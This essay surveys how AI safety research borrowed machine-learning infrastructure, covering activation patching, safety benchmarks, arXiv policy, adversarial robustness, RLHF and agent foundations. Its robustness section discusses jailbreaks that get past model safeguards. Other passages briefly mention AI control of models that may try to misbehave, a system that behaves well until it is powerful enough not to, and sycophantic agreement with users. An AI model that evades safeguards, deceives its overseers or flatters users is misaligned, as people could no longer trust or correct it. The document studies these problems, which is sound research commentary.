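Activation patching, in which a researcher swaps internal states between runs of a model, is a good example of an experiment that needs both borrowed and home-made software. Suppose she wants to find the parts of a language model that help it recall where the Eiffel Tower is. In the version described by Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, she runs the model three times:

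- In the clean run, she gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, the intermediate numbers that each part of the model computes.
- In the corrupted run, she gives it "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome" instead of "Paris".
- In the patched run, she gives it the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites one part's activations with the ones she saved from the clean run.

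If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that part carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. Researchers usually repeat the patched run across many layers, word positions and pairs of prompts, according to *PatchLens* (2026).

To measure the shift, she takes the model's raw score for "Paris" in each run and subtracts its score for "Rome". She then calculates how much of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs the patch closed:

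$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose a small model scores 3.2 in the clean run, 0.2 in the corrupted run (where it can hardly choose between the cities) and 2.0 in the patched run. The result is

$$\frac{2.0 - 0.2}{3.2 - 0.2} = \frac{1.8}{3.0} = 0.6$$

so patching this one part closed 60% of the gap. A result of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Results can fall outside this range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. A patched score of −0.4, for example, would give −0.2, because the patch pushed the model further towards "Rome".

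Activation patching results are easy to misread. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model with two parts that must both work for it to answer correctly. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run changes nothing, because the other still has the wrong information. To find both, the researcher has to put corrupted activations into the clean run and see what breaks. But if either part is enough on its own, this second test misses both, because the model can still answer correctly using the intact part.

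The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. An earlier study disrupted prompts with random noise and concluded that models recall facts mainly in their early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, an open model from OpenAI, with 145 pairs of prompts. Random noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as when they swapped one landmark for another, regardless of how many neighbouring layers they patched at once. But on some arithmetic tasks with another model, GPT-J, the effect was more concentrated with swapping than with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, though they do not claim that the earlier result was an illusion.

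### Who built the software

PyTorch does the arithmetic in an experiment like this. It turns a researcher's instructions into operations on chips, and during training it calculates how each number in a network should change. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) presented it in *PyTorch* as a general library for deep learning. Many of them worked at Facebook, and others at Google, NVIDIA, Twitter and the universities of Oxford and Warsaw.

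The company Hugging Face maintains the next layer, the Transformers library, which contains the code for hundreds of model designs. A researcher can use it to download and run a model with a few lines of code. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), installations rose from 20,000 a day in late 2020 to more than 3 million a day five years later, though automated systems probably account for many of them. Over the same period, compatible trained models increased from about 1,000 to more than 750,000. The PyTorch Foundation (2025) announced that the latest version runs on PyTorch by default.

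Safety researchers built the layer above that. Neel Nanda had worked on interpretability at Anthropic, where Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built Garcon, an internal tool for examining models. After he left, he became extremely frustrated with the public alternatives. He writes in his notes on TransformerLens that there were good tools for using and training models, but very few for working out what happens inside them. So he wrote the library in 2022, modelling it closely on Garcon. It lets a researcher save any activation and overwrite it in a later run, which is all that activation patching requires. A good programmer could do the same directly in PyTorch, but would have to work out where to find the activations in each model.

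For several years, the safety researchers who developed TransformerLens rewrote every new model design inside their own library, even though Hugging Face already had code for it. This was slow, and any difference from Hugging Face's code could introduce errors. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes how the developers stopped doing this after working for more than a year on a replacement, for which they had sought donations through the funding site Manifund. The new version runs Hugging Face's own code and adds a thin layer for reading and changing activations. With the borrowed code, the library now covers 48 designs and about 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families at its previous major release.

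Safety researchers also borrowed the idea behind activation patching. The technique applies causal mediation analysis, a method for finding the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect. Zhang and Nanda credit its use on language models to a 2020 paper by Jesse Vig and colleagues, who were studying gender bias.

Dangerous-capability evaluations followed a similar pattern. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a toolkit it uses for many of its tests of frontier models. An evaluation in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Other groups can run the same evaluation on another model without rewriting it. AISI worked with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, to publish dozens of ready-made evaluations. According to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*, these cover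 cybersecurity and safeguards, but also coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Machine learning researchers had long used tests of the last three to measure progress in capabilities.

AISI released Inspect less than a year after the British government founded the institute, and Nanda wrote the first version of TransformerLens largely by himself. Software made specifically for safety research has been fairly quick and cheap to produce, which suggests that missing infrastructure is not always hard to replace. But both tools are useful only because other people had already built the models and the software that runs them, including PyTorch, which a small safety group could not have produced in a year.

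### Shared data, shared code and a score

Zhang and Nanda could retest an earlier finding because the model, the prompts and the method were all public. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that openness of this kind explains why machine learning has progressed so quickly. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford who dismisses warnings of AI extinction, credits three practices:

- Researchers publish their data.
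- They publish their code in a form that other people can run again exactly.
- They compete on challenges, each with a public dataset, an agreed task, a score and a leaderboard.

Donoho calls the result "frictionless reproducibility". Someone who hears about a new finding can rerun the experiment within minutes, change one thing and publish any improvement, which the next person can improve in turn. The score settles which version is better. Donoho thinks progress is noticeably slower in fields with only two of the three practices.

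Donoho also believes that these practices would have produced many striking advances by other methods even if deep learning had not taken off in 2012. In earlier decades, challenges had repeatedly brought computers up to human performance at tasks such as recognising faces and voices, using different techniques. But Donoho himself notes that companies spent billions of dollars on deep learning, and that the world's computing power had grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones began to spread. Open data, code and challenges spread during the same years, so his claim is hard to test because their effect is difficult to separate from that of money and computing power.

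Still, his list is useful for comparing branches of AI safety. Adversarial robustness has all three practices. Anyone can download HarmBench, a collection of 410 kinds of harmful behaviour, run a published attack on an open-weight model and compare the success rate with other people's.

Dangerous-capability evaluations only partly have shared code, public tests and competition among researchers. Inspect provides the code, and a public test called WMDP measures knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Researchers can compete to remove that knowledge from a model. But evaluators have good reason to keep their most sensitive tests private, since the questions could help someone build a weapon.

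Alignment training and scalable oversight also have public data, code and scores, though many of the scores measure something other than safety. Interpretability has shared models and code but a weaker tradition of scored challenges. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 survey of safety benchmarks by Richard Ren and colleagues, left out research on making models transparent because that research had no well-established benchmarks. Researchers have since proposed some, but it is hard to agree on how to score an explanation of a model.

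Interpretability was the largest subfield in Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, even though it has no agreed score. Such a score may matter more for a subfield's maturity than for the number of papers it produces, because without one researchers have trouble telling whether a new method is better than the last.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers who compete on a score will improve whatever it measures, which may not be what its name suggests. Ren and colleagues tested this by checking how closely safety scores followed general capability. They analyzed 27 base models, trained only to predict text, separately from 26 models trained further for chat or following instructions.

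They started with twelve ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined each model's results into a single capability score:

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s result on test $j$, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights $w_j$ are chosen so that this single score captures as much of the variation between models as possible. For the chat models, it captured about 71%.

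Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They called correlations below 40% low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
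|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises common moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just agree with the user | −66.8% |
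| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model. On some others, more capable models scored worse because they agreed too readily with users and knew more that could help someone make a weapon, which is a reason not to treat capability as safety in general.

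Measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show how capability can get into a safety score. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The models score

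$$0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$$

$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

The first model looks much better calibrated only because it knows more. Among the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

A benchmark's correlation with capability across models is arguably harmless if researchers use the benchmark to compare two training methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that researchers will limit themselves to that use. Google DeepMind, for instance, had reported part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had intended that part only as a comparison. That part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

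Another objection is that a benchmark can measure a real safety property even if that property improves as models become more capable. A model that stops repeating medical myths because it knows more medicine is safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers should then leave the problem to developers, who will fix it anyway, and work on problems that will remain in more capable models. This is sensible advice for choosing projects, but someone still has to check that the improvement continues.

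The study also covered only 26 models, so a correlation has to reach about 39% in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Many of the models came from the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would. The result for GCG attacks is therefore consistent with no relationship, but the correlations near 80% are too large for these limits to matter much. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study recommends rechecking benchmarks as training methods change.

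Ren and colleagues' strongest conclusion is that alignment theory has been a counterproductive guide to machine learning safety research. Their evidence is that plausible verbal arguments often failed to predict which benchmarks would track capability. That is a good reason to measure a benchmark's correlation with capability instead of guessing it. But they did not test whether theory can identify dangers in systems that nobody has built, and they agree that speculation can help spot possible failures.

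The study also describes work that counts as safety research mainly because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. According to the study, some of this work differs from ordinary capabilities research only in its framing and list of authors. It adds that grant applicants have an incentive to describe their work in terms of safety. The study does not count how often either kind of relabelling happens.

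### Preprints, conferences and forums

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists have long posted papers on arXiv, a free website, before peer review. Safety researchers could use it from the start, and Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to activation patching gives some idea of how much they rely on it. Of its 30 references, 26 are to preprints, three to posts on the Alignment Forum and one to a blog. Many of those preprints later appeared at conferences, but the guide cites the free versions. Most of the works date from 2022 or 2023, so researchers were building on one another's results within months.

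Conferences offer reviewers, a deadline and a credential that employers recognise. The three largest machine learning conferences take place every year, so a researcher whose paper is rejected by one can revise it and try another within months. A doctoral student can publish several papers this way before looking for a job. A separate safety journal could have provided reviewers, but it would have taken years to gain the same standing with employers.

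LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are evidence against the inheritance claim, because people worried about AI built them. LessWrong dates from 2009, before deep learning took off. The Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical work, opened in 2018. An author can post an argument that no conference would recognise as a paper and get detailed criticism the same day.

Some forum work became part of the formal literature. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing whether researchers have correctly explained how a model does a task, appeared on the Alignment Forum in 2022, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite it as a well-known example of such a test. In 2023 Heimersheim and Jett Janiak posted an analysis of how a small model completes the documentation in computer programs. Later that year, Zhang and Nanda used it as one of the cases for comparing activation patching methods.

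The forums gave the dedicated AI safety community a place to develop ideas and methods before many machine learning researchers were interested, but they account for less of the later increase in conference papers. The field inherited some of its publication channels from machine learning and built others itself, and the ones it built mattered most when the field was small.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

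Safety researchers also share the problems of the channels they borrow, including the surge in submissions to arXiv. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by an average of about 10% a year until 2024 and about 40% a year after that. Wen Le (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled.

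AI tools have made papers much faster to write, but volunteers still screen them for arXiv. The volunteers were seeing more papers with very little content and more single studies split into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was responsible for much of the poor work, and that other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

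On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, including rejected ones. It also kept its 2024 limit of three active submissions per submitter at any time. Boboris describes the monthly limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its screening and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

The monthly submission limit did not immediately reduce total submissions, which reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, but the daily rate rose by only about 1% because October is a day longer. One month is too short a period to judge the policy. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to get around it by taking turns submitting.

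For the same reason, few safety researchers are likely to reach the limit. A professor with many students can let them submit their own papers, but someone who works alone with AI agents doesn't have that option. Avasthi (2026) objects that researchers with these tools can now go from question to result in days, and that arXiv has made the pace of science depend on how many hours its volunteers can spare.

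Other recent rules may affect safety research more. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, which makes it slower to publish an argument about AI risk that contains no experiment. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author; before that, an academic email address was enough. Authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, now risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). Safety researchers did not make these rules and cannot change them. They can still post on their own forums, but a forum post helps less when someone needs a publication record to get a job.

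## Comparing subfields with and without this infrastructure

If borrowed infrastructure made AI safety grow quickly, the subfields that could borrow the most should have grown fastest. Papers accepted at the three largest machine learning conferences since 2019 allow a rough test. About 95% of the safety papers date from 2023 or later, so a subfield's total roughly measures its recent growth.

In the table, "full" means researchers could take nearly everything they needed from machine learning, "part" means they had to build some of it or find it elsewhere, and "little" means machine learning had little they could use. The ratings are rough judgements.

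| Subfield | Trained people | Computing power | Open models | Software | Publication channels | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Full | Full | Full | Part | Part | 657 |
| Alignment training | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | 298 |
| Scalable oversight | Full | Full | Part | Full | Full | 164 |
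| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Part | Full | Part | Part | Part | 55 |
| Agent foundations | Little | Little | Little | Little | Part | 27 |

Interpretability researchers wrote much of their own software and at first published largely on blogs and forums. For years, open models were too weak to attempt many of the tasks that matter for scalable oversight. Evaluators need biologists and security specialists as well as machine learning researchers, and they need a company's permission to test a model before its release. They also keep some of their tests private.

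Of the six subfields, the two with the least infrastructure have the fewest papers. If infrastructure had no effect, this would still happen by chance one time in fifteen. The evidence is even weaker than that because anyone who rates the subfields' infrastructure already knows which subfields are large. Among the other four, paper counts don't follow the ratings closely. The largest has four times as many papers as the smallest, and interpretability has the most, although its researchers had to build more of their own infrastructure than researchers in alignment training or robustness did.

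The order of the bottom two is uncertain, because Silva and Oduro's count had them the other way round.

Some smaller subfields show that access to infrastructure is not enough to produce many conference papers. AI control researchers try to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to misbehave. Other researchers deliberately train "model organisms", models with a particular fault, to study that fault. Both groups routinely use borrowed models and software, yet the three conferences accepted only 9 papers on control and 5 on model organisms, both fewer than on agent foundations. However, both subfields are only a few years old, and some of their work may appear under other headings because the count puts each paper in a single category.

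### Trends since 2005

A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, major papers and the founding of organisations. The share of events in foundations and strategy, which includes agent foundations, forecasting and philosophical work on global risks, fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety's share rose to about 60%.

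This fall in share happened mostly because the total number of events grew. Leaving out grants, the genealogy has 9 events for the early period and 82 for the late one, while the number from agent foundations fell only from about six to about five. The late period is also much shorter, and the genealogy's compiler searched recent years more thoroughly. Agent foundations did become quieter, with fewer recorded events after 2021 and the last in 2024, when its oldest organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave up technical research.

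The compiler also searched arXiv for phrases associated with each line of research:

| Year | Training from human feedback | Mechanistic interpretability | AI safety as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

Each column comes from a separate search, so the first two are not simply parts of the third. The number 657 appears in both tables by coincidence. Here it is the number of preprints on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, up from 34 in 2020, and in the earlier table it is the number of conference papers on all kinds of interpretability over eight years.

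From 2021 to 2025, papers on training from human feedback increased 71-fold. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, the subfield with the most conference papers, increased 9.5-fold, slightly less than the 10.9-fold rise for safety as a whole. Its paper count was not growing unusually fast until 2025, when it rose 2.6-fold.

That jump came soon after Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders, in July 2024. These small networks break a model's activations into parts that people may be able to interpret. Training such a collection takes far more computing power than most university groups have. The timing fits the inheritance argument, although safety researchers at a company built this infrastructure for interpretability. The count would also have risen if interpretability researchers had merely switched to sparse autoencoders from other methods, because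 "sparse autoencoder" was one of the search phrases.

### Slow progress in adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness had every kind of infrastructure from the start, along with a clear problem and an agreed score. In the standard version of the problem, an attacker may change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 steps out of 255, usually too little for a person to notice, and tries to make a network misclassify it. The main defence is to train the network on attacked pictures:

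$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, and $L$ is the error made by the network $f$ with parameters $\theta$. The attacker chooses the change that maximizes the error. The developer then adjusts the parameters to minimize the average error under attack.

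RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures the share of pictures that each network still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of them correctly without an attack but none under attack. A defence from 2018 scores 44.04% under attack. Later defences reached 65.87% in October 2020, 70.69% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024, and the 2024 network was still in first place in April 2026. The score rose by 22 points in about two and a half years, but by only 8 points in the next five and a half.

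More computing power is unlikely to bring image classifiers up to human performance on attacked pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading network on 300 million artificial pictures and estimated what larger runs would achieve. They estimated that matching people with existing methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, about 12 million times as many as Meta used to train Llama 2 7B. In a small test, people agreed with the original label for only about 90% of the attacked pictures, because the attack had changed the others too much. A score of 73.71% is therefore better than it looks, since the realistic ceiling is about 90% rather than 100%.

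Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on such attacks, kept a list of papers about them that had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda University also reports that a classifier trained on his list had found another 2,806 by September 2026. Most of these papers are not in the conference count of 298, which covers only three venues and leaves out work classed as reliability research.

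Many proposed defences did not work. RobustBench includes several published networks that score below 2% under attack. Others looked good until someone designed an attack specifically for them; one 2021 defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

The papers did improve researchers' understanding of the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. The paper estimates that real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, whereas the pictures an ordinary network confidently calls cats vary in about 3,060. Those pictures nearly fill the space of possible pictures, so for almost any photograph of a dog there is a very similar picture that the network would call a cat.

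In a simplified model of this, the expected squared distance from a random picture to a set with $d$ dimensions, out of $D$ in total, is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

plus a term that depends on the size of the set. With 20 dimensions the distance is about 500, and with all 3,072 it is about 50. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, as their explanation predicts. But training a network to resist attacks might lower the dimension as a side effect, so the correlation does not prove that high dimension causes the weakness. Even the most robust networks were still far from the human figure.

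When the subfield turned to language models, machine learning supplied even more people, models and software. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, whose team includes Carlini, argue that the problems nevertheless became harder to define, to solve and to evaluate. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, illustrate all three difficulties:

- Everyone can agree that a network has mistaken a cat for a dog, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. An attacker can also write anything at all, so there is no equivalent of the limit of 8 steps per colour value.
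- A computer can search efficiently for the worst change to a picture. With language models, attacks devised by people still beat automated ones, so defenders could not reliably find the worst case and train against it.
- Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked, and some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success. Companies also update closed models without notice, so nobody can be sure of repeating a result.

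Public tests such as HarmBench let researchers in the subfield share data and code and measure results with a common score. Donoho credits these practices for machine learning's speed, but Rando argues that they are much less useful when researchers cannot trust the score.

The main objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones, and that companies now surround them with filters and monitors. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers have protected users, but reply that the improvement is in typical cases, and that a determined attacker could still get harmful answers from most models. This distinction is persuasive, but their full title, which says that the subfield "Is Not Making Any Progress", is too strong, because a safeguard that stops most casual misuse is useful even if an expert can defeat it.

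All of this is consistent with the claim that infrastructure made AI safety grow. Adversarial robustness did produce a lot of papers, and adding the neighbouring categories of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and safeguards raises its conference total from 298 to 783, more than interpretability's. But the case is a reason not to expect a well-equipped subfield to solve its problems quickly.

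### Success in training from human feedback

Training from human feedback had the same advantages and became standard practice. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and companies now use later versions of it to make chatbots follow instructions.

Good infrastructure did not make the method popular immediately. Four years after the 2017 paper, the arXiv search found only 25 papers on the subject. The steep rise began in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that the method could help sell a product and while companies were releasing the first good open chat models. The annual counts fit both the inheritance argument, in which the open models drove the rise, and a commercial explanation, in which ChatGPT did.

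Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety each year, estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work in some sense on adjusting finished models in this way, with funding from most of the industry. That is close to the roughly 600 people McAleese counted in the whole dedicated technical safety community. Few of them appear in his count because their work is now ordinary product engineering, so a subfield's success can remove it from measures of AI safety.

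This success also means that the borrowing has gone both ways, because the chat models that safety researchers download are trained with a method that other safety researchers helped to invent.

The method's contribution to long-term safety is more doubtful. According to Arb, the approach depends on assumptions such as models finding it hard to deceive people without practice. Making today's chatbots more obedient does not test that assumption very well.

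### Other reasons the subfields differ

The paper counts do not match grant funding, the obvious alternative explanation to infrastructure. The genealogy's compiler could trace only about $1 million in grants specifically to interpretability, compared with $96.7 million for evaluations, yet interpretability had twelve times as many conference papers. Agent foundations and scalable oversight also received more grant money per arXiv paper than the average subfield.

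These figures are weaker evidence against the funding explanation than they seem. About two-thirds of the money for evaluations consists of the planned budgets of Canadian, Australian and European government bodies, which also cover other work. Interpretability has large sources of money besides grants. Anthropic pays its own interpretability team, universities pay professors, and investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. The comparison shows that earmarked grants did not determine which subfields published most, though total spending might have.

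Unpublished work matters most for evaluations. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations with about 100 staff in total under evaluations, 122 under interpretability and 18 under agent foundations, including 10 at MIRI before it closed its technical programme. Evaluations and interpretability thus had similar numbers of dedicated staff but very different numbers of conference papers. Arb's latest review, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists 53 papers on evaluations of capabilities, autonomy and weapons knowledge, almost as many as the three conferences accepted in eight years. The person who shared *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a survey by the think tank IAPS, on LessWrong called counting papers crude because it misses their quality and sometimes misses valuable work in other forms.

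A problem's difficulty could raise or lower the number of papers about it. If nobody knows how to start on a problem, few people will write about it. But if it is easy to start on and hard to finish, people can keep publishing on it indefinitely. For example, researchers published new defences against attacks on image classifiers and others published ways to break them, but much of this work would have ended if someone had solved the problem.

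The most serious problem with the comparison is that machine learning's tools helped determine which subfields exist. Interpretability is by definition the study of trained models, so it could hardly have developed without them. Its use of machine learning's models and software is therefore weak evidence that those tools made it grow faster than another approach to the same danger would have.

A fairer comparison would be between different ways of studying the same question, such as deception. An interpretability researcher can look for signs of lying in a model's activations, an evaluator can put the model in a situation where lying would help it achieve a goal, and a theorist can ask under what conditions an agent would have reason to lie. If infrastructure drives growth, the first two approaches should produce more papers than the third. Because all three concern the same danger, differences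 between questions could not explain that pattern, but differences in funding still could.

Relabelling adds to the bias, because only work that resembles ordinary machine learning can easily be relabelled as safety research. One compiler of the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI, later thought that some papers by Dan Hendrycks should not have been on it. The compiler thought they were good work but would have appeared even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. Agent foundations gains very little from relabelling, since few people outside AI safety do similar work.

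### Choosing questions that the tools can answer

Some critics think the well-equipped subfields grew because researchers chose questions to suit their tools. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued this in *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024. He begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment researchers would agree on basic concepts and then make faster progress, but he writes that this hope is basically dead.

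Nate Soares of MIRI had already made a related complaint. He expects an AI system's abilities to become general quite suddenly at some point, and its good behaviour to carry over much less well. That would break many of the safety properties researchers had established earlier. He surveyed current proposals and concluded that they mostly neglect this problem.

Both men favour theoretical work that struggles to attract people, so they have a stake in the argument, but some evidence from elsewhere supports them. Arb admits that its reviews mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. Researchers who use machine learning's publication channels also take on its incentives. A former quantitative trader, new to the field, had Anthropic's Claude read and summarise nearly 4,000 papers for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since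 2020*. The trader judged that most were not substantive, and blamed academics' need for novel papers that other academics will cite. Academics do face that incentive, but the judgment is one newcomer's impression, and the collection under-represents blog posts.

The usual defence is that people learn about neural networks by experimenting. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the effective altruism community, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments and intuition, often through crude tricks, and that alignment will probably progress the same way. The value of tractable work is also hard to predict. One reader of Wentworth's essay recalled that when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, nobody could tell whether a program that wrote amusing stories was a step towards general AI or a curiosity. The reader thought interpretability might be in a similar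 position now.

Adversarial robustness is a good test case for this dispute because its researchers knew that defending against small changes to pictures was a simplified problem. Solving it would not have made AI secure, but they thought any secure system would have to solve it. They learned how easily a defence can appear to work when it doesn't, how to test one properly, and that even this narrow problem was extremely difficult. Rando and colleagues want more work of this kind on language models because they think people who cannot solve small, precise problems have little hope of solving large, vague ones.

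So working on problems that existing infrastructure made easy to study did teach researchers something, and much of it was bad news they needed to hear. This defence is weaker for dangers that can't be reproduced well on a small scale. For example, a system might behave well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so, and researchers can't assume that tests on weak models will reveal much about that danger.

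Some interpretability researchers have responded by choosing narrower goals. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers use simple tools on specific safety problems and check the results on related tasks, instead of trying to work out everything a model does. Wentworth could see this as moving even further toward problems that are easy to study. But it gives researchers a way to find out that a tool is useless, which a detailed description of a small model often does not.

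Infrastructure predicts how much work a subfield produces only roughly, and it predicts progress poorly. It mainly separates agent foundations from the large experimental subfields, and it does not rank those subfields correctly by volume. Alignment training and adversarial robustness had the same advantages, but alignment training changed how companies build every major chatbot, while robustness researchers have not solved their simplest standard problem after more than a decade. Dangerous-capability evaluators had less infrastructure to borrow and published few conference papers, yet governments and companies already use their tests on new models.

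## Why no single discipline supplies agent foundations

Little of machine learning's infrastructure was useful for agent foundations, but people in other disciplines have studied rational choice, proof and computation for much longer. Agent foundations researchers took many of their methods from those disciplines. Reviewers and jobs have been harder to find, mostly because no single discipline covers the field's central questions.

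### An agent inside the world it models

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces these questions through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy, like any real agent, lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so she can study and alter herself, and others can predict her.

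Theorists understand agents that are separate from their environment fairly well. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI. It has to be more powerful than every environment it considers, so it is a poor model of an agent that is part of its environment.

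A very simple choice is enough to cause trouble for Emmy. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. Standard decision theory compares what it can expect from each action. If the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero, and the comparison breaks down:

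$$P(\text{result} \mid \text{take five}) = \frac{P(\text{result and take five})}{P(\text{take five})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

An agent that relies on proofs can do even worse. Imagine one that searches for proofs about how much money each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the five brings more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". The agent can reason as follows:

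1. If P is provable, a long enough search will find the proof, and the agent will take the five.
2. It will then get five dollars, so the first half of P is true.
3. It will not have taken the ten. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove step 4 can also prove P.

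So the agent proves P and takes the five. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof is valid.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example of an agent picking the smaller note to show that researchers have no sound account of "what would happen if I acted differently" for an agent that can model itself. People answer such questions easily, but nobody knows how to formalize their reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect future AI systems to pick the smaller note.

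One attempted fix makes the agent act at random now and then, so that it learns what each action leads to. This often works, but a random act can have different consequences from the same act done habitually. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her intentions perfectly. She might get away with a random theft that nobody could foresee, but the interviewer would never hire a person who planned to steal. If she learned only from the random thefts, she would wrongly conclude that stealing is a good strategy.

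Emmy's ability to change herself raises further problems. She may want to build a more intelligent successor, or become one, without losing her goals. If she trusts her future self because she trusts whatever her own reasoning will prove, her beliefs become inconsistent. If she trusts her future self for no reason, she may put off a task forever because she can always do it later. She also has to keep the parts of her mind from working against one another.

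### Logical induction

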